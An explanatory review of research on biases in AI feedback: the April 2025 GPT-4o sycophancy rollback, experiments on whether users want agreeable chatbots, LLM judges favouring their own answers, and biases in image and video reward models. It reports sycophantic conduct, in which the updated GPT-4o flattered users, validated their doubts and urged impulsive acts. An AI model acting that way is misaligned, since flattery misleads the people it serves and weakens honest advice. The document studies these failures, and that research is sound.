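On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

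OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had individually looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. It believes the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

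A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can reverse what training rewards. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 3 on users' ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the answer loses 0.4 points overall and training discourages it. At a weight of 0.4, it gains 0.2 points and training encourages it.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before launch, but none of the tests it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

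The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same approval that the new signal had rewarded. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when trials with users look good.

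This is the clearest public case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy in a deployed chatbot, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change. OpenAI had also seen the chatbot's memory of users make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested a similar effect in 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

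### Whether users want more agreement

Experiments on users appear to give conflicting results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that people prefer and trust sycophantic chatbots (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). They first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

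The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or found fault with them. On seven-point scales, the people whose side it took rated its answers 0.46 points higher, and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher, than the others did. They also trusted it more, were more convinced that they had been in the right (by 1.03 points) and were less willing to apologise or make amends (by 0.49 points).

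*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no demand for extra sycophancy. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how much tax someone owed. Before most of these decisions, participants talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The default version imitated ordinary consumer chatbots, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. The figure was 77% for a version told to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

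Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. The researchers carried out this choice for a random 1% of participants, so it had consequences. All three effects are tiny. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points, almost three times as much as the extra sycophancy lowered it.

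The findings are compatible because the experiments compared different levels of agreement. In the preprint of the *Science* paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for their two versions of GPT-4o. One treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do. The other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants therefore preferred roughly the usual amount of agreement to consistent disapproval, which doesn't show that they wanted more agreement than usual. In the *Science* paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann instead started from the usual level of agreement and increased it.

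The subject matter differed too. People may want more reassurance about how they treated a friend than about a tax estimate, because a verdict on the friendship affects their self-image more. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may affect choices more in such personal matters.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic, one more strongly than the other. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points below the default for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version's ratings differed significantly from the default's. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with 81.9%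 of answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the more strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

The experiment had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences between the default and sycophantic versions. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its readiness to disagree, so people may have rated the accuracy-first version lower for being colder. Still, all three sets of results fit a pattern in which users' approval rises as a chatbot moves from disapproval to the usual level of agreement, then levels off. OpenAI's trial users did like an unusually sycophantic model, but that update also changed many other things.

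If users' approval does level off as answers become more agreeable, a reward model trained on their choices could still keep rewarding agreement beyond that point. It might learn that more agreement is better from comparisons between critical and moderately agreeable answers. None of these experiments trained a reward model on its participants' ratings, so this is only a possibility.

The studies also seem to disagree about harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used the default chatbot made choices further from their initial leanings than people who had no chat, which narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on this gap. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so their results cannot show whether the agreeing version made people more sure of themselves or the disapproving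 version made them less sure.

### Warmth, feelings and claims to a human life

Sycophantic answers often sound warm and personal, and a judge might reward that tone separately from the agreement. Human-like, or anthropomorphic, text ranges from pleasantries such as "happy to help" to claims of having feelings, experiences or a human life. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that told a user it was spending time with its four sisters.

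They measured human-like tone with GPT-2, an older language model, by comparing how probable a text s is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

human-like tone(s) = log [P(s as the words of "he" or "she") / P(s as the words of "it")]

A score for human-like talk is positive for "Hello!", which a person is more likely to say than a thing is, and negative for computer code. Across five preference datasets with more than 400,000 examples, preferred answers scored slightly lower than rejected answers to the same prompts, though greetings were an exception. One dataset, UltraFeedback, records GPT-4's preferences, so the finding covers an AI judge as well as people. In a smaller study, people felt that pleasantries made answers wordier and less informative, and that phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" could mislead.

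The team then trained a model to give less human-like answers. It performed as well as before, and annotators preferred its answers because they contained more information and were more honest about what a language model can do.

The result from the preference datasets may partly reflect length and depth of analysis, because texts with a more human-like tone tended to be shorter and less analytical. Raters who simply wanted fuller answers would therefore seem to dislike human-like talk. The score also does not separate harmless friendliness, such as "I'm happy to help", from false claims about a personal life, such as a model's story about its four sisters.

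In a more controlled test of tone, the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite replies in the voice of a close friend without changing their content, and 804 people each rated one reply. The friendly style did not significantly change quality ratings or people's willingness to use the chatbot again. It did narrow the gap in moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity) between replies that agreed and those that disagreed.

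In another of the experiments, 801 people read AI-written advice that the researchers had labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Advice with the human label scored 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for moral trust, even though a human-sounding style added almost nothing to the ratings.

The datasets show a slight preference for answers with a less human-like tone, but the experiment found almost no effect. There is even less evidence on explicit claims of feelings or a human life. None of these studies had a reward model or an AI judge score counterfactual pairs that differed only in such a claim. That test is worth running because a chatbot's claim to a human life might raise its scores as the human label did, if the rater believed it.

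## Judges that favour their own outputs

AI judges often grade answers that they or a closely related model wrote. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour these answers more than their quality justifies. It can distort leaderboards that include the judge, and training in which a model grades its own answers.

### Separating favour from quality

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be right to do so. Suppose a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times, 20 more than an even split. If an independent panel picks the judge's answers in 60 of the same pairs, those answers are probably better, and only 10 of the judge's 20 extra picks are bias.

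Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, turned this subtraction into the DBG score, the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge. They assume that a judge scores an answer by its true quality, plus a bias b if the answer is its own. If δ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and the rival's, then

DBG = average over questions of [sigmoid(δ + b) − sigmoid(δ)]

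The first term is how often the judge picks its own answer, and the second is how often an unbiased judge would pick it. Chen and colleagues estimated the second from a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly undervalued its own answers, picking them 52.3% of the time when the panel picked them 54.5% of the time. Comparing Qwen only with its rival, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, would have suggested self-preference, because Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

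The same bias b produces different DBG scores depending on the quality gap. A b of 0.5 raises the judge's win rate from 50% to 62% when the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when its own answer is much better (δ = 3).

Poor judgement can also look like self-preference. Chen and colleagues found a DBG score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, and concluded that larger models are less biased. But a judge that guesses will pick its own answer half the time, however bad that answer is. If the panel gave the smaller model 8% of the wins, guessing alone would produce a DBG score of 42. Roytburg and colleagues estimated that judges' uncertainty accounts for almost 90% of the self-preference they observed, as cited in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

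The panel may be biased too. On 100 questions, Chen and colleagues' panel and human annotators gave one model similar win rates (66% and 63%), but they agreed on only 74 of the individual pairs. Using several judges cancels out biases that differ between them, but not biases they share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If a judge writes long answers and the panel overrates long answers, the DBG score will understate the judge's self-preference.

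### How much judges differ

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges choose between answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They showed each judge its own answer and a rival's in both orders, and counted only consistent choices. As a baseline, they used pairs of answers by other models and counted how often the judge chose the one they had designated as the target:

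self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer − share of baseline pairs in which it chooses the target

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

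More capable models were not reliably fairer. Yang and colleagues found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. They also tested whether each model could identify the better answer when the quality gap was large, and 13 of the 20 did so at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 both scored 82% on this test, but one had a self-preference of 0.024 and the other 0.226. These findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because much of the improvement Chen's team saw with size may come from models gaining a basic ability to judge.

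Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline also removes the effect of a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for lists. But their baseline includes every pair twice, with each answer serving once as the target, so it equals half the share of consistent verdicts regardless of the judge's preferences. A judge that prefers lists and writes lists will therefore still appear to favour its own outputs.

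The matching is also rough, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer. The researchers meant to exclude the scoring models' families, but they tested two Gemma models, which Google makes, as it does Gemini, one of the scoring models. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the rival answers matched with them are actually better, and the test understates Gemma's self-preference.

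In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that some judges underrate themselves. They had models judge one another's answers on Arena-Hard and turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did on average, while GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. On their own set of 100 prompts, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so these percentages depend on the starting rating, and their signs are more informative than their sizes.

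The team then trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the consensus. This narrowed the range on their own prompts to between −15% and +4%, and raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. The team acknowledges that the method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) found that every judge favoured its own answers. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven did.

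| Judge | Places higher than other judges rank its answer | Score for its own answer, relative to other judges' (0–5 scale) | Share of rival answers it ranks below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
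| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last column shows why a simple win rate can mislead. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers below most of its rivals' answers, but still higher than the other judges ranked them. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges already placed its answers second on average, so it could have gained only about one place. Scores can mislead too, as GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, which suggests it is a strict grader.

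The outside judges in this study were also competitors, so any judge that promoted its own answer pushed the others down. If all eight promoted their own answers equally, the measured bias would overstate the true effect by one seventh. The outside judges may also share mistakes. Ansari and colleagues cannot yet rule this out because they have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' verdicts.

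The effect was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the same models ranked simulated consultations with patients. It may be smaller still when a judge can check an answer against explicit requirements. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or no self-preference when four models revised text to meet checkable instructions. But Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Pombal and colleagues (2026) in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective yes-or-no criteria.

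### Image captions and CVs

Vision-language judges also favour their own text. For *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. All 12 then scored every caption, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced 1.3 million scores. The researchers rescaled each judge's average scores to the same mean and spread, which removes differences in strictness. They then did the same for each caption writer, which removes differences in quality.

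All 12 judges favoured their own captions in both settings. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption, which mistook wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most of the other judges scored that caption below their average. A weighted combination of five judges favoured its members' captions much less than each member favoured its own, and matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone. These results concern text about images, so they don't show whether a model that both makes and judges pictures would favour its own pictures.

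In hiring, applicants may use a language model to polish a CV that an employer's language model then screens. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common. After adjusting for quality, they estimated the major models' bias towards their own versions over the human-written ones at 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs.

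Much of this may be a preference for AI-written text in general, because the results were mixed when judges compared their own versions with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own versions over Llama 3.3 70B's, but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own. Ansari and colleagues cite a similar finding from medicine, where Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges' preference for AI-written clinical answers depended more on length and language than on whether the judges could tell who had written them.

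### True and false authorship labels

Authorship labels allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the stated author of an answer without changing the answer. Chae and colleagues also removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. The judges scored these selections from 1 to 7 without reading any text written by a model. Each model's selections were still recognisable, and a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

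Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. The result therefore depends partly on which judges are included, although an analysis that kept all ten and let the bias vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

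In the second experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored almost equally. They labelled each selection as "your own selection" in some runs and as the work of "another language model" in others, regardless of which model had made it. With the first label, the judges' own selections averaged 4.92 and the other models' averaged 4.91. With the second, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. The label changed the score by 0.43 points, and the real author made almost no difference. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six of the judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's.

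The team repeated the test with research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a common style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

When Ansari and colleagues revealed the real names of the models behind the medical answers, however, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. One possible reason is that real names carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite work by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. A judge may also not recognise a product name as its own, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Hiding names does little to reduce self-preference, since most of the bias in the medical rankings was present without them.

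### Recognition, familiarity and shared training

One explanation is that judges recognise their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. Fine-tuning models to improve this ability increased self-preference roughly in proportion.

A commenter on Panickssery and colleagues' work suggested that a model could favour its own answers without recognising them. To judge an answer to a subjective question, a model in effect answers the question itself and compares the results. Two runs of the same model are more likely to agree than two different models, so the judge will tend to approve of its own answer. This explains self-preference in general, but it doesn't as easily explain why training a model to recognise its own text would increase that preference.

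The label experiment shows that believing an answer is its own can change a judge's score, but not that judges form this belief when nobody tells them who wrote the answer. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. In this small study of models trained to have different characters, a judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising the writer's character when the writer came from their own model family.

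A second explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and tends to assign high probabilities to text it might have written itself. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each piece of text)

According to Ansari and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges rated text with low perplexity more highly than people did, so a judge could favour its own writing without recognising it. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same attractive style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Style seems to matter, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of self-recognition, because rewriting also removes clues a judge could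 use to recognise its own text.

Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference because their judges did not favour their own characteristic choices of story ingredients in the unlabelled test. This result shows that familiar taste may not be enough to cause self-preference. It is weaker evidence about familiar style, since a familiar choice of ingredients is different from a familiar sequence of words.

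The third explanation, shared training, can account for judges favouring related models. In the captioning study, LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that had reused parts of its training data or of the model itself. Four judges built on Qwen models also tended to favour one another. Among the medical judges, models ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues do not separate family preference from self-preference. However, if judges did not favour related models, including those models' answers should have roughly halved the figure. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) provides a cleaner test by excluding judges' own answers.

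AI judges may also favour similar models from outside their own family. The Decoder reported on CAPA, a measure that compares the mistakes models make, and on experiments in which AI judges tended to favour models with mistakes similar to their own.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of shared training by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. When the resulting models judged each other's answers against their own, their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' own chat versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that shared training makes judges fairer. Two models that learn to write alike may show little preference for their own answers over each other's, but both may favour their shared style over a third model's.

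### What could come from preference data

Human raters' choices are unlikely to teach a model to favour an answer because the model wrote it, since an ordinary preference record does not label either output as "your own". The effect of that label and the model's ability to recognise its own text therefore probably both come from other training.

Preference data could still contribute to familiarity. If raters favour cheerful answers with bullet points, training on their choices will push a model to write that way, and may also lead it to reward that style as a judge. But a model can find its own style familiar without preference training. Chen and colleagues found self-preference in models that had only learned to predict text. Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points at that stage and 0.2 after further training. Guessing may explain part of the higher score, but the comparison provides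 no evidence that further training increased self-preference.

The clearest way for a reward model to pick up an AI judge's bias from preference data is through labels the judge supplied. If GPT-4 favours its own style, for example, a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences in UltraFeedback may learn to favour that style too, even though the reward model writes no answers. This could partly explain why reward models respond to styles typical of particular language models, but they could also inherit such preferences from their base model. To find out, researchers could train two reward models from the same base on the same pairs of answers, one with GPT-4's choices and the other with people's.

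## Colour, brightness and polish in judges of images, video and sound

As with text, researchers test judges of images, video and sound on counterfactual pairs that share a prompt. Some visual features are easier to change in isolation than the length or tone of a text. For example, raising every pixel's red, green and blue values by the same proportion brightens a picture without changing what it shows.

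Colour saturation measures how far a colour is from grey. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) uses a common definition, which compares a pixel's three values:

saturation = (largest value − smallest value) / largest value

A grey pixel with the values (100, 100, 100) has a saturation of 0, a dull red (200, 100, 100) has 0.5 and a pure red (200, 0, 0) has 1.

Adding detail to a picture requires an editing model rather than such a formula, and the model may change other things too. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) used an editing model to alter single attributes in 100 pictures of faces, then checked the results on unedited photographs in case some edits had come out better than others.

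Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of brightness most directly. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, they had eight vision-language models score how well 500 generated pictures matched their prompts, before and after various edits. Brightening changed GPT-4.1's average score by between −0.1% and +6.4%, depending on the kind of picture. GPT-4.1-mini's rose by between 1.7% and 11.1%. GPT-4o's fell slightly for people and illustrations but rose by 13.7% for indoor scenes. The original scores were low, so even the 13.7% rise was only from 1.14 to 1.29.

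Brightening pictures raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 5.9% with the ordinary instructions. Telling it to ignore superficial changes did not help, as its scores then rose by 6.2%. Brightness should not affect whether a picture shows the three flamingos that a prompt asked for, though it might make a dim flamingo easier to see. The study has human scores only for the original pictures, so it can't show whether people would also score the brightened ones higher.

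The evidence on saturation is less direct. *EditReward* (2025), which introduces a reward model for edited images, reports that the model sometimes overrates images with vivid colour. It gave one over-saturated picture 3.8 out of 4, while human experts gave it 2.0. The paper attributes the error to the vision-language model on which the reward model was built, but a few examples cannot establish the cause or show how often this happens.

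### Vivid and muted pictures

A judge's preferences can also show up in a generator trained on its choices. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. They had two models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, produce 16 versions of each picture, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. They repeated the procedure with nine reward models.

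After looking at sample pictures, Shen and colleagues concluded that HPSv2 favours bright light, dense detail and vivid colour, while PickScore favours dim light, simple compositions and muted colour. In an expanded version of the study, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), GPT-4 scored the outputs on brightness, complexity and vividness, and the researchers interpret higher scores as more of each quality.

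| Generator | Judge that chose the training pairs | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The choice of judge made a large difference to BrushNet and almost none to FLUX.1 Fill. On one benchmark, GPT-4 gave BrushNet's pictures 79.4 out of 100 for overall quality before training, 79.9 after training with HPSv2 and 82.7 after training with PickScore. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures scored 83.9 before training, 84.7 with HPSv2 and 84.2 with PickScore. Shen and colleagues explain that BrushNet's pictures were already vibrant, so HPSv2 made them too vibrant, while FLUX.1 Fill's plainer pictures benefited from the added vibrancy.

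Another possible reason is that training changed FLUX.1 Fill less than BrushNet. HPSv2's average score rose by 0.31 points for the BrushNet model trained on its choices, but by only 0.13 for the FLUX.1 Fill model. In addition, training on a judge's choices can make a generator's colours more vivid only if some of the 16 versions are more vivid than others.

The table shows that HPSv2 leads to more vivid pictures than PickScore does, but it does not show whether PickScore favours muted ones, because it has no scores for the generators before training. *Follow-Your-Preference++* again used GPT-4 to score 1,000 chosen and rejected pictures from each judge's training data. In HPSv2's data, the chosen pictures scored 4.1 points higher than the rejected ones for colour and 3.6 points higher for composition. In PickScore's data, the differences were −0.2 and 0.2. These results fit a preference for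 vivid, complex pictures in HPSv2, but for PickScore they suggest indifference more than a preference for muted ones.

### Detail that the prompt does not mention

At the ICCV conference in 2025, researchers reported what looks like the reverse problem. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP score richly detailed pictures too low. A short caption leaves out most of what a detailed picture shows, so CLIP finds the two less similar. The researchers express this with an approximate formula:

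CLIP score ≈ S / √(T × (S + E))

T is the amount of information in the prompt, S is the amount the picture shares with the prompt, and E is the amount of extra information in the picture. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the picture shows all 4. With nothing extra, the score is 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1. With 12 units of extra detail, the score falls to 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5, although the picture still shows everything in the prompt.

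To test this, Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts and had language models add suitable detail and style. Six image generators then made pictures from the original and the richer prompts. CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore gave lower scores to the pictures from the richer prompts for all six generators, while a predictor of aesthetic quality that ignores the prompt gave them higher scores. But HPSv2's average fell by only 0.001 for five of the six generators, for example from 0.277 to 0.276.

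No human judgments confirm that the detailed pictures in these 800 pairs were better. A more detailed prompt can also make a generator shrink or hide something the original prompt asked for, which would justify a lower score. The researchers filtered out prompts that changed the original idea, and experts who checked 1,000 items from a related dataset found that 95% of the pictures met the requirements.

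In another comparison, the same judges mostly chose the more detailed picture. Ba and colleagues paired pictures that users had preferred in PickScore's dataset with new ones that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had made from richer prompts. PickScore chose the new picture in 75% of pairs and HPSv2 in 72%. The researchers assumed that the new picture was always better and counted the other choices as errors. Many of the older pictures came from weaker generators, so the result may reflect overall quality more than detail, but it does show that these judges do not reject detailed pictures outright.

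The two findings can both hold. A caption would not need to mention vivid colour or bright light, so a judge can reward them and still penalise extra objects or scenery. HPSv2 may also combine two opposing tendencies on detail itself, a penalty inherited from CLIP and a preference learned from raters who chose more complex pictures. That would explain why its scores barely moved in the test with 800 prompts. The inpainting study also compared versions of the same picture made for the same prompt, which probably differed less in content than pictures made from short and long prompts. Researchers could separate the two tendencies by adding detail to one picture in steps, having HPSv2 score each version against both a short and a full caption, and asking people to judge the same versions.

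### Requests for ugly pictures

A preference for beauty is clearly a bias when the user has asked for something else. In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) took 300 ordinary image captions. For each, they picked two to four qualities, such as lighting, clarity or colour, and had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for a picture that was bad in those respects. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten one. Reward models then scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, and a correct judge should prefer whichever picture fits it better.

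A large vision-language model decided which picture that was. To check its decisions, 18 people labelled a sample of 40 images. Excluding ties, the model's decisions matched their labels 92% of the time.

| Judge | Share of pairs in which it preferred the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
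| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The bias varied widely between reward models. HPSv3 preferred the wrong picture more often than the right one, while PickScore usually followed the prompt. CLIP and BLIP, which had no preference training, did better than all the reward models. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training, not the difficulty of the prompts, caused the errors. This inference is reasonable for the reward models built on CLIP or BLIP, but weaker for HPSv3, because they did not test its base model, Qwen2-VL, without preference training.

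A more controlled test of emotion used pictures of happy people, edited to look sad, angry or afraid in an attempt to change only the emotion. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher than the happy original in 44% of cases for sadness, 32% for fear and 19% for anger. The figures for BLIP were 95%, 79% and 96%.

Abstract and experimental art also scored poorly. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* a score of 1.73, although the caption described the painting. Its average for ordinary pictures from Google's Nano Banana generator was 12.1. Paintings differ from generated pictures in many ways besides beauty, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap. But a generator trained on these scores would learn to avoid such styles whatever the reason.

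There is a good case for favouring beauty by default. Most prompts don't mention lighting or composition, and most people who type "a dog on a beach" probably want an attractive picture. In a study by Ba and colleagues, ten annotators comparing pictures for 300 prompts preferred a generator trained for visual quality to its untrained version 71% of the time. Guo and colleagues accept that an average taste exists but object to enforcing it on someone who has asked for a blurred, clashing or frightening picture, which may serve satire, social criticism or experimental art. A judge could satisfy both sides by rewarding beauty only where the prompt leaves the choice open. PickScore's 85% suggests that preference training does not rule this out.

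### Stillness and narrow scores in video judges

The best-measured bias in video judges concerns motion. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) made three altered versions of each of 120 edited clips, all of the original length. One showed every second frame twice, another showed every fourth frame four times, and the last repeated the first frame throughout. Video judges often include a consistency measure that rises as neighbouring frames become more alike, so a frozen clip gets a perfect score on that measure.

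One of the altered versions got the top score in 80% of cases from VideoScore and in 76% from VideoReward, two reward models for video. Li and colleagues treat this as a bias against motion, but three of the four candidates were altered, so random choice would give 75%. Comparisons between two clips are more informative:

| Judge | Preferred the original to the version with every second frame doubled | Preferred the original to the frozen version |
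|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 58% | 50% |
| VideoReward, overall score | 35% | 43% |
| VideoReward, motion-quality score | 11% | 7% |

VideoScore's ratings barely depend on the amount of motion, while VideoReward tends to favour clips with less of it. This bias is by far the strongest in VideoReward's separate score for motion quality, which should have exposed the problem. Human raters preferred the original to the version with doubled frames in 96% of votes. Claude Opus 4.8, prompted as a judge on a different set of clips, gave frozen clips only 3.71 out of 7 but gave the doubled version 5.38, slightly more than the original's 5.29.

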